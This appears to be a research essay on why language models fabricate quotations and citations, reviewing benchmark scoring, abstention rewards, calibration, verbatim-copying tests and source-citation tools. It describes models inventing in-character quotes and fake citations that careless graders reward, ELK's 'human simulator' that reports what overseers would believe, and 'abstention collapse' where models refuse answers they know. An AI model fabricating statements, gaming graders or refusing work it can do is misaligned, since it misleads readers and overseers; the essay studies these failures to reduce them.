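Pretraining alone won't teach a model to admit that it has no statement to report. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) proves that a pretrained model's error rate on arbitrary facts is at least roughly the share of those facts that appear exactly once in its training data. If 20% of birthdays appear once, we should expect the model to get at least about 20% of them wrong. Many political remarks also appear in only one local news story. The theorem doesn't strictly cover the senator's remarks, because they follow a pattern and it assumes answers that don't. But her exact wording is nearly as hard to work out as a birthday.

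Later training could correct this, but the usual way of scoring models rewards guessing. In their 2025 preprint, Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined mark each answer right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". Suppose the model composes a quotation from the senator about this year's bill, and it has a 10% chance of matching her words exactly. If a right answer gets one point and anything else gets none, the quotation gets 0.1 points on average and abstaining gets zero, so inventing a quotation always has the higher expected score.

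Their remedy is to penalise wrong answers and to state the penalty in the question. The instructions tell the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. If c is the chance that the answer is right, its expected score is

c − (1 − c) × t/(1 − t),

which is above zero exactly when c is greater than t. At t = 0.75 the penalty is 3 (the preprint misprints it as 2), so the senator's quotation is worth 0.1 − 0.9 × 3 = −2.6. Abstaining still scores zero and now wins easily.

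The 2026 paper tested this scoring with 4,326 factual questions on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, all of which have since been superseded. Stating the stakes made the models abstain more, but at penalties of 3 and 9 all four had negative scores, so each would have done better by never answering. A negative score at a penalty of 3 means that more than a quarter of the answers a model gave were wrong, although it had been told to answer only if it was more than 75% likely to be right.

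The same experiment shows why a developer might hesitate to make a model more careful. The researchers had each model answer twice and abstain if its answers disagreed. This reduced errors, but it cut Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 71% to 61% and Grok 4's from 49% to 36%. On a leaderboard that counts only right answers, both models would have scored lower. With a penalty of 1 for each error, the same change raised Gemini's score from 0.43 to 0.52.

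Penalties for wrong answers don't fully solve the problem when a person's statements are predictable. Suppose the senator's office issues the same sentence about almost every tax bill, so a guess has an 80% chance of being exactly right. At t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points, so the guess scores 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 on average and a calibrated model should print it. One in five of these quotations would be false, and the model would have no record of any of them. Raising t to 0.9 lowers the guess's average score to −1. Developers could also train the model on bills about which she said nothing, because her usual sentence is always wrong for those.

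### Graders who go by how a quotation sounds

All these calculations assume that the grader knows what the senator said. Training involves huge numbers of answers, and looking up every quotation takes a lot of work, so a grader may check only whether a quotation sounds right. In-character fabrications would pass that check, because they sound right by definition.

Suppose the grader looks up a share v of the quotations and gives a point to any other that suits its speaker. The invented quotation about this year's bill is then worth

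(1 − v) × 1 + v × (−2.6).

If the grader looks up one quotation in five, the expected score for inventing one is 0.28, so inventing still scores better than abstaining despite the penalty of 3. The grader would have to look up about 28% of quotations for abstaining to score better. It would also punish some true reports. If the senator unexpectedly backed the bill, her real words would look like a mistake, and training would push the model back towards her old position.

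Developers increasingly use language models as graders, which makes this worry more practical. The 2025 preprint notes that such graders may sometimes mark a bluff as correct, and that WildBench, the only one of the ten benchmarks not graded simply right or wrong, may rank "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains hallucinations.

*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) offers the nearest evidence on what careless grading rewards. The study tested 12 open-weight models, some base and some at later stages of training, on 900 questions about law, science and medicine. Some questions had a well-known source, some an obscure one and some none at all. When the prompt didn't mention citations, base models invented them in 15.8% of answers and the further-trained models in 39.5%. When the prompt asked for citations, the rate fell to 2.5% for the base models but rose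 to 68.9% for the further-trained models. Asking for a longer answer raised the further-trained models' rate to only 47.1%, so length explains only a small part of the increase.

This pattern suggests that training teaches models to invent, but there are other explanations. The base models rarely cited anything, so they had few chances to invent a citation, and following an instruction to cite could produce the same pattern. A fourth base model, which Naboulsi added later, invented more when asked for citations, as the trained models did. Most of the increase was also present after the first stage of further training, in which models imitate example answers, before training used anyone's preferences between answers. Naboulsi's verdict on whether the reward causes the inventions is "possibly, but not proven", because the study didn't change the reward during training.

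Naboulsi also built a grader that scored only surface features of citations, such as their number, their format, and whether the authors and journals looked plausible, without checking whether the cited works existed. It scored the further-trained model's answer above the base model's in 86% of pairs. But when both answers had the same number of citations, it rated 856 of 904 pairs as ties. So it rewarded models for giving more citations, and hardly at all for giving more convincing-looking ones.

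This is a cruder failure than judging a quotation by how much it sounds like the speaker, and it might be harder to avoid. A grader with the same habit would prefer an answer with a quotation to an honest "I can't find a statement". This experiment couldn't test whether graders also reward quotations for sounding like the speaker, because its grader had no information about any author's style or views.

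### The direct translator and the human simulator

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a more general form of the problem. In its thought experiment, an AI guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what the vault's camera will show. A thief might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera, so that the picture looks normal. A person watching the video can't see the tampering, but the AI may represent it internally because predicting the picture depends on it. The developers therefore train an extra part of the AI, called the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?"

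People can train the reporter only on cases where they know the answer, and two very different reporters would do equally well on those. A *direct translator* puts what the AI represents about the vault into terms people understand. A *human simulator* predicts what a person would conclude from the video and reports that. They disagree only when the tampering is good enough to fool people, in which case the direct translator reports that the diamond is gone and the human simulator reports that it is still there. Training therefore gives no reason to prefer the honest reporter. If the people who label the answers make mistakes, the human simulator scores higher because it copies them.

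When asked for a quotation, a direct translator would say whether the model has the senator's actual words. A human simulator would give whatever the grader would believe she said. If the grader expects her usual line, that can be the same sentence the model would produce by simulating the senator.

Quotations are an easier case than the vault because a developer can often look up what a senator said, whereas Christiano and colleagues want a method that works even when nobody could discover the truth by looking. Training questions based on transcripts can include statements that would surprise a grader, and a human simulator would get those wrong. But nobody can look up a remark that was never recorded, and a transcript shows what the senator said but not whether the model remembers it.

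### What abstention training costs

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested reward schemes like these on factual questions. Its three-way reward gave a model 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. The training method samples several answers to the same question and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. Under a two-way reward that gives −1 to everything except a right answer, the model learns nothing from a group of one wrong answer and one "I don't know", because both score −1. Under the three-way reward, "I don't know" scores higher and becomes more likely.

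They trained models on one set of questions and tested them on that set and three others. These are the average results for Llama 3.1 8B with no documents to consult. The share of abstentions is what remains after right and wrong answers.

| Method | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting only | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| Fine-tuning on right answers | 24.8% | 75.2% | 0% |
| Fine-tuning with "I don't know" labels | 19.9% | 33.5% | 46.6% |
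| Two-way reward | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% |
| Three-way reward | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |

Compared with the two-way reward, the three-way reward lowered the share of right answers by 5.7 percentage points and the share of wrong answers by 42.8 points, avoiding between seven and eight errors for every right answer lost. This would be a very good trade for quotations, because a missing quotation is usually less harmful than a false one.

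The trade-off gets worse if the reward favours abstention more strongly. Wei and colleagues tried giving half a point for abstaining. On the questions they had trained the model for, with documents available, wrong answers fell from 19.4% to 15.8%, but right answers fell further, from 56.6% to 50.5%.

The third row of the table shows a simpler approach. The researchers found the questions that the model failed in all of 256 attempts, changed their answers to "I don't know" and fine-tuned the model on the result. It learned to abstain, but did so too often. On a test of school mathematics, which wasn't part of the training, it abstained on 91.3% of the problems and solved 2.4%, compared with 83.0% solved before any of this training. With the three-way reward, the model solved 84.6% and abstained on 2.7%, so the caution it learned on factual questions didn't spread to problems it could do.

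*Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) sets an adjustable penalty of λ points for a wrong answer, so a model scores better on average by abstaining when its chance of being right is below λ/(1 + λ). The paper suggests a λ of 1 for homework help, which gives a threshold of 50%, and 100 for medical diagnosis, which gives a threshold of about 99%. By this rule, a request for someone's exact words should probably have a high λ, while a request for the gist could have a lower one. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that changing the reward for abstaining directly controls the trade-off between accuracy and hallucination.

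*KARL* (2026), however, describes "abstention collapse" under the same fixed rewards of 1, 0 and −1 that worked in TruthRL. A model that is right less than half the time on most questions earns more reward by abstaining on all of them. Once it stops answering, it no longer produces the correct answers it would need to learn when to answer. TruthRL's success may therefore depend on the model and questions used.

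Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, studied when this kind of collapse happens. In one experiment, they paid a small model b points for "I don't know" and r points for a right answer to a school mathematics problem. Before training, the model got p = 70.1% of problems right when it answered. A simple comparison predicts that answering survives if

p × r > b,

so "I don't know" should start to crowd out answers when it pays more than about 70% of what a right answer pays. They ran this and six other set-ups, which included finding bugs in programs and checking logical proofs. No run on the safe side of the line ended in collapse. In six of the seven, including the mathematics, they also found a payment far enough on the other side for every run with an accurate checker to collapse.

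The comparison uses the model's average success rate, which could cause problems with quotations. If the model can recall 70% of the quotations users ask for, a reward of 0.8 points for "I can't find one" could teach it to give that answer every time, even for quotations it can recall, such as last year's famous statement. Setting the reward too high had a similar effect on code. Bottman and Oblomkov trained two models to report bugs, and when the reward for a confirmed bug was three times the break-even level, the models labelled only 45% and 52% of the correct programs as correct.

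None of these experiments trains or tests a model on quotations. Their questions have short answers, such as a name or a number, or answers that a program can check. Naboulsi's study of citations is closer, but it compared existing models and trained none. A direct test could ask a model about a few hundred public figures whose statements are well documented, covering subjects they did and didn't speak about. It would score exact words against transcripts and include requests for imitations, so that a model couldn't do well just by refusing everything that mentions a real person.

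### Attaching a probability to a quotation

Another approach leaves the model free to answer but trains it to say how sure it is. In *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), Damani and colleagues at MIT have the model give an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) writes the reward as

R = y − (q − y)²,

where y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The squared term is called the Brier score, and the model minimises it on average by stating the true chance that it is right. For the senator's quotation with its 10% chance, claiming certainty earns 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−1) = −0.8 on average. Stating 10% earns 0.01. In general, an honest model earns c² for an answer with a chance c of being right, so it also gains by finding better answers.

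Logarithmic scores also reward honest probabilities, but the paper shows that using one instead of the Brier score removes the incentive to be correct. If an answer has an even chance of being right, giving it with 50% confidence would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, while giving a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence would earn 0. *ConfTuner* (2025) also uses the Brier score, but applies it directly to the probabilities a model gives to confidence levels from 0 to 100. In its example, training changes a misplaced 99% confidence to 5%.

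This reward does not teach a model to withhold doubtful quotations, because a guess honestly labelled as 10% likely to be correct still receives slightly more than zero. The model will print the invented sentence with "10% confident" beside it. That is honest as long as the two stay together, but people copy quotations without the notes. Confidence training therefore works best combined with a rule that the model shows no quotation when its confidence is below a high threshold.

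### Would a strict model refuse to play a part?

A model that has learned not to attribute invented statements to people might also refuse to write the imaginary speech. Some evidence suggests that training for good behaviour can harm role-play. *Too Good to be Bad* (2025) tested leading models on characters from across the moral range and found that they portrayed villains less faithfully than good characters, and had most trouble with traits such as deceit, manipulation and selfishness. The paper attributes this to a conflict with safety training, which is plausible but hard to establish by comparing how finished models play different characters. Imitating a senator also differs from playing a liar, because the senator may be honest.

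In *HARPO*, Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested more directly whether a model can improve at fiction and factual accuracy together. They trained a grader to find passages in an answer that the source doesn't support, and to compare pieces of writing for quality. The model being trained gets a reward for writing quality only if the grader finds no unsupported passages. The usual alternative, linear mixing, adds the rewards for quality and accuracy, so good prose can partly make up for an invented claim. The share of creative writing in training also falls from about 95% at the start to 5% at the end.

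With this method, the small model Qwen3-4B raised its creative-writing score from 16.95% to 27.54% and lowered its hallucination rate on questions about supplied documents from 3.29% to 1.02%. Training on creative writing alone raised the writing score further, to 43.35%, but it also made the model less faithful to its sources, raising its hallucination rate on another test from 7.34% to 24.31%. Training for both aims gave up much of the possible gain in writing.

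The improvement is somewhat uncertain because Yu and colleagues ran each experiment once and measured hallucinations with the same grader they had used in training. On a standard test, that grader caught only about 72% of the faulty answers, so the trained model may partly have learned to write errors the grader misses. Compared with simple mixing, the method produced fewer hallucinations in summaries but slightly more on the document questions, and it scored lower on creative writing.

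In the senator's case, the gate would have to depend on the request. Every sentence of an imaginary speech lacks support in the record, so a grader that treated the speech as a report would never reward good writing. The gate should therefore apply to claims that she said something, but not to openly imaginary words. Developers' honesty rules make much the same distinction. Sturgeon and colleagues found that light role-play barely changes how a model represents facts, which gives some hope that training can restrict claims about what someone said without damaging role-play.

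To find out whether strict training causes refusals, researchers could send a model the two requests from the top row of the table before and after training, then count refusals and speeches so full of disclaimers that they no longer read like speeches. People who know the senator's work could rate the likeness without knowing which version of the model wrote each speech. If the model invents fewer reports after training but refusals and likeness stay about the same, the objection fails. If it also refuses more imitations, it has learned to avoid real people instead of separating the two tasks.

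### Would it only learn to hedge?

A model could also respond to training by adding "reportedly" or "I may be misremembering" to its quotations without getting any better at telling which ones it made up. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a similar problem with the vault's reporter. One proposal was to reward reporters for answers that vary more, since a human simulator tends to give the same reassuring answer. But a reporter could earn that reward by picking at random among the stories that fit the video. A model rewarded for sounding uncertain some of the time could likewise hedge at random.

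The model's internal state may be a better basis for its hedges. Naboulsi trained a probe on the internal state of an 8-billion-parameter model as it wrote citations, and the probe separated real citations from invented ones with an AUROC of 0.886 on new questions. Question difficulty explained almost none of this result. A probe trained on general true and false statements did no better than chance on the same citations (0.434), so a signal for whether a claim is true may not show whether a source is real. The result comes from one small, compressed model, and nobody has shown that it holds for quotations.

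A model can represent the right answer internally and still write the wrong one. In one of Bottman and Oblomkov's set-ups, training rewarded the model for giving the wrong verdict on logic problems, and it learned to do so. A probe from before training could still read the right verdict from the model's internal state, so training had changed what the model wrote without removing the information. A developer who sees more hedging therefore can't tell from the words alone whether the hedging reflects what the model represents.

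The test is to compare how often a model hedges real and invented statements attributed to the same speaker, so that a familiar name can't explain the difference. Suppose a model attributes 100 statements to a senator, 20 of them invented. If it hedges half of the real statements and half of the invented ones, 20% of both the hedged and unhedged statements are invented, so the hedges don't help the reader identify inventions. If it hedges 16 of the 20 invented statements and only 8 of the 80 real ones, two thirds of the hedged statements are invented, compared with only 4 of the 76 unhedged ones.

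## Tying quotations to a source text

Hedging and abstention both depend on a model's ability to tell remembered words from composed ones. A developer can avoid that dependence by letting an assistant put quotation marks only around words copied from an identified document. When a user asks what a senator said about a bill, an assistant that follows this rule has five things to do:

1. Retrieve a document in which she may have spoken about it, such as an interview transcript.
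2. Select the passage that answers the question.
3. Copy the passage.
4. Compare the copy with the document, character by character.
5. Confirm that she is the one speaking.

If any step fails, the assistant abstains from quoting, though it can still describe her position in its own words.

An ordinary program should compare quotations with their source text, because language models are bad at it. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) tested models on legal citations altered to give the wrong page of the right case. Most of the altered passages contained a verbatim quote, so searching the cited page for the quoted words would have revealed the error. GPT-5.4 caught only 48.5% of the altered citations and wrongly flagged 15.6% of the correct ones. The wrong page usually concerned the same dispute, and the models accepted that overlap as sufficient. Invented in-character statements overlap similarly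 with the speaker's real ones.

A text search can confirm that the words are in the document, but not that the document is accurate or that the words are hers.

### Five quotations from one interview

In an imaginary radio interview, the host says, "Critics say this bill would punish working families." The senator replies, "I'd vote for this bill if it left out the fuel tax." An article then attributes five quotations to her, and a program searches the transcript for each one.

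| Quotation attributed to the senator | What is wrong with it | Exact search |
|---|---|---|
| "This bill is an attack on every taxpayer" | Invented | Catches it |
| "I'd support this bill if it left out the fuel tax" | Altered wording | Catches it |
| "I'd vote for this bill" | Her condition is missing | Misses it |
| "this bill would punish working families" | The host said it | Misses it |
| Her full sentence, with a curly apostrophe where the transcript has a straight one | Nothing | False alarm |

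The search catches the invented quotation even if it sounds like her. The host's line is harder to catch when it is attributed to her, because it appears in the transcript and fits her record closely enough that a reader has no reason to doubt it. ChatGPT's misattribution of "balanced and fair" to Volodymyr Zelensky would have passed the search for the same reason.

If the transcript labels its speakers, a program can search only the senator's answers. News articles are harder because they often name a speaker once and then continue for several paragraphs. The *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* describes an answer in which Copilot credited the broadcaster ZDF with a finding about forest fires that came from Clair Barnes, a researcher at Imperial College London. Naming the author in the prompt isn't always enough, since some models on AttriBench still omitted the author.

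The shortened quotation is an example of what Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hallucination to Scheming*, call pragmatic distortion, which means misleading people with statements that are technically true. They surveyed 50 benchmarks for misleading output and found that all test for fabrication, but only three touch on pragmatic distortion. Requiring whole sentences would fix this quotation, but it wouldn't help if the senator had stated her condition in the next sentence.

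An exact search for quotations in a source text can raise more false alarms than it finds real errors. In *TenetBench* (2026), a language model judged whether other models' answers broke professional codes of ethics, and quoted a fragment of the answer as evidence. An exact search failed to find 506 of 1,343 fragments. Of these, 288 matched the answer except for missing formatting symbols, 133 were shortened or reordered, and 85 were not in the answer.

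A program can avoid most such alarms by ignoring formatting and treating both kinds of apostrophe as the same. Allowing differences in wording is riskier. The altered quotation in the table keeps 10 of the senator's 12 words, so a rule that required only an 80% match would accept it. That rule could also accept a quotation that omitted the word "not".

### Why having the document isn't enough

Sometimes the assistant can't open the document at all. Scott Shambaugh guessed that this had happened with his blog. When this happens, the assistant should say that it couldn't read the page.

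The retrieved document may also contain invented quotations. While Ars Technica's story about Shambaugh was online, a character-by-character comparison with it would have marked every false quotation in the story as accurate. A chatbot's summary of a report is no better as a source. The comparison has to use the speaker's own post, a transcript or a recording, or at least a document whose author worked from one of these.

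Even with the right document in its input, a model may change text it is supposed to copy. This probably explains some of the 13% of quotations from BBC articles that assistants got wrong. In *When Copying Is Hard*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked models to reproduce passages from contracts, scientific papers, computer code and random strings. Three small open-weight models copied the text without error 51.9% of the time on average. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a much larger model, did so 56% of the time on the contracts.

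In one case, a model copying a random string changed a capital P to a lowercase one. In others, models replaced a word with a plausible alternative, stopped too soon or continued past the end of the passage. The researchers measured how strongly a model preferred each correct token with the margin

Δ = score of the next token in the source − highest score of any other token.

The margin was large for most correctly copied tokens and close to zero where errors occurred. This suggests a risk for quotations, although the study didn't test it. If a speaker chose an unusual word, a more typical one may score nearly as high, and the model may write that instead.

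These scores understate how well the models copy, because a model also failed if it chose the wrong passage or, for contracts, used the wrong output format. Fine-tuning the small models on the tasks raised their average score to 91.3%. Adding a program that controls when copying starts and stops raised it to 95.2%.

The best recent models copy short passages almost perfectly. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had 14 models use clinical guidelines to answer 222 medical questions and back each claim with a verbatim quote. All 1,065 of Claude Opus 5's quotes matched the guidelines, apart from trivial formatting differences in a few, compared with only 69% of quotes from Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model.

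But Opus's quotes fully supported only 37.1% of its claims. In one answer, it recommended low-dose aspirin from the twelfth week of pregnancy, with a quote that mentioned the aspirin but not the week. Most of the missing evidence was in the sections Opus had read. When another model searched those sections for better quotes, the share of supported claims rose to 85.1%. Opus had copied its quotes accurately, so its main weakness was in selecting passages. A model writing an article could make the same mistake by putting the senator's real words after a sentence that goes beyond what she said.

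### Letting software do the copying

A program can prevent copying errors by restricting what the model may write inside quotation marks. *Strategies for Span Labeling with Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method in which the model begins a quotation with a token from the source and can then only write the source's next token or close the quotation. The model can't replace "vote for" with "support", but it can still end the quotation early, after "I'd vote for this bill".

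A similar restriction didn't improve average accuracy in the copying tests by Zhang, Gao and colleagues (51.6% with it and 51.9% without), partly because it didn't help models find where a passage should begin and end. It also failed completely on the contracts, where the copied text had to fit a special format.

Such restrictions require control over each token, which developers often lack when they use a company's model over the internet. *A Unifying Scheme for Extractive Content Selection Tasks* (2025) instead lets the model write its version, then replaces it with the most similar passage in the source. This corrects small errors, but the passage most similar to a wholly invented quotation could be about something else, so the program should reject weak matches.

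The model can also give only the location of a quotation and leave software to insert the words. The programmer Simon Willison credits this idea to Matt Yeung, who called it Deterministic Quoting in 2024. Anthropic introduced a feature of this kind in 2025. According to Anthropic's developer guide *Citations*, the software divides a document into sentences and the model cites them in an internal format, which the software then turns into the quoted text and its position. If the document is "The grass is green. The sky is blue." and the question is about the grass, the citation covers characters 0 to 20, which is the first sentence and the space after it.

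Anthropic guarantees that these citations point to real places in the documents. The smallest unit is normally a sentence, so a citation can't leave out the condition at the end of the senator's sentence. Developers can set their own units, which the guide suggests for transcripts. Each unit could then be one speaker's answer with the name attached.

The guarantee doesn't cover the claim that accompanies a citation, which the model still writes, so an application would need to check any quotations there as well. Anthropic also doesn't promise a citation for every piece of information a developer asks for, and the feature can't cite scanned pages that have no extractable text.

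### Training models to quote and to name their sources

The best-known attempt to train models to quote from memory is Quote-Tuning, by Zhang, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable by Design*. It scores an answer by its overlap with Wikipedia:

score = 25-character strings in the answer that also appear in Wikipedia / all 25-character strings in the answer.

The model writes several answers to each question. A program pairs a high-scoring answer with a lower-scoring one of similar length, and training makes answers like the high-scoring one more likely. The average score rose from 34.9% to 54.5% for a chat version of Llama 2, and from 25.7% to 59.2% for a base model continuing Wikipedia articles.

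This doesn't make quotations reliable. Twenty-five characters is only about five words, and the score doesn't distinguish one long passage from many short fragments, so a false quotation assembled from common phrases could score well. The trained model also doesn't mark which words it has copied or cite their source.

Later work has trained models to quote documents in their input. *Even Small Reasoners Should Quote Their Sources* (2025) presents two small models trained on about three million examples to give literal quotes with the number of the source. But when someone asked one of these models who the wife of chess player Magnus Carlsen was, it talked about his life instead of saying that the sources didn't mention her. The paper also proposes rewarding models for quotes that match their sources. A program that checks for matches ignores style, so this would avoid the problem of graders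 who judge a quotation by how it sounds.

Chen and Ou (2026), in *Automated IEP Generation from Traditional Chinese Parent-Teacher Interviews via Corpus-Grounded Feature Diffusion*, trained a small model to draft education plans from interviews, including quotes from the parents. Fine-tuning on 582 examples raised the share of quotes it copied verbatim from 25% to 81%. The test used only ten interviews, all synthetic, so these figures are rough.

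Developers can also teach a model where it learned something. Khalifa and colleagues did this in 2024 by attaching identifiers to documents during further pretraining, but only with artificial biographies. *Cite Pretrain* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) extended the idea to Wikipedia, web pages and scientific papers, using titles as the identifiers. Simply adding the title to the end of each document achieved little. With this method, only 2.4% of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's citations were correct on questions about scientific papers.

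The team then added synthetic questions and answers that trained the model to go from a title to its facts and from facts to their title. This raised the figure to 32.6%. GPT-4.1, without this training, scored zero by this measure on the same questions, although its answers were much more accurate. The comparison is a little unfair to GPT-4.1, because the team could limit the Qwen model to a list of real titles. That limit rules out invented titles, but the Qwen model still chose the wrong title about two thirds of the time.

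If the model names the right title, a program can fetch that document and compare the quotation with the text. This check is needed because the model can name the right title and still misremember the words. In a separate test on fictional documents, the trained model named the right title 95.2% of the time when it had the full text, but only 54.2% of the time when it had just a question and its own answer. Naming the source of a half-remembered remark is probably closer to the second task.

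### Private remarks, cost and readers' trust

Much of what people say never gets into a public document. If the senator makes a remark to a reporter by phone, an assistant that quotes only from documents can't use it until the reporter supplies a recording or notes. Even if the quotation matches the notes, that doesn't prove the senator said those words. Training alone can't supply the remark either, since it wasn't in the training data, but a well-trained model would decline to quote it. Training alone works better for a famous line such as "Read my lips", which a model can recall without a document.

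An assistant that finds no record of an event also shouldn't conclude that it didn't happen. The *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* describes how Perplexity found nothing on a Georgian broadcaster's site about a gesture Elon Musk had allegedly made, and then wrote that, according to the broadcaster, he had not made it.

Comparing two strings takes almost no computation, but retrieving documents and having a model read them adds computation to every question. Huang, Chen and colleagues estimate that a standard retrieval method needs about 130 times as many input tokens per question as their trained model. Their training added 2.75 billion tokens of synthetic text, about seven times the original amount, but this was needed only once. For a 30-token question, retrieval increases the input to about 3,900 tokens, so the synthetic text is equivalent to the input for roughly 700,000 questions.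 Training on a token takes about three times as much computation as reading one, so the two methods break even at around two million questions.

A popular assistant would soon pass that number, so training looks cheaper for documents that rarely change. It is less suitable for news, because the model would need more training to learn each new speech, whereas retrieval can use a transcript as soon as it appears. Abstention training is also a one-off cost, but part of the saving comes from not giving users the quotation they wanted.

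Citations can also make readers too trusting. *Search Arena* (2025) analysed which answers from web-searching AI systems people preferred. Citations that supported a claim made an answer more popular (coefficient 0.29), but irrelevant citations helped almost as much (0.27). In a large experiment, *Human Trust in AI Search* (2025) replaced some valid links with broken or irrelevant ones and found no detectable change in trust.

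*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025) found that participants who checked citations trusted the answers less. When they checked citations that the researchers had chosen at random, they trusted the answers no more than answers without citations. Checking may not have lowered their trust, because sceptical people may check more often.

A citation could even lower the detection rate, d = s × h, where s is how often readers suspect a false quotation and h is how often checking then exposes it. A link to the source raises h but may lower s. In a made-up example, if h rises from 60% to 95% while s falls from 50% to 20%, readers catch 19% of false quotations instead of 30%. An assistant could instead display the surrounding passage, with the speakers' names, next to each quotation. Readers of a quotation from the senator's interview would then see that it was the host who spoke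 of punishing working families, and that the senator's support for the bill was conditional.
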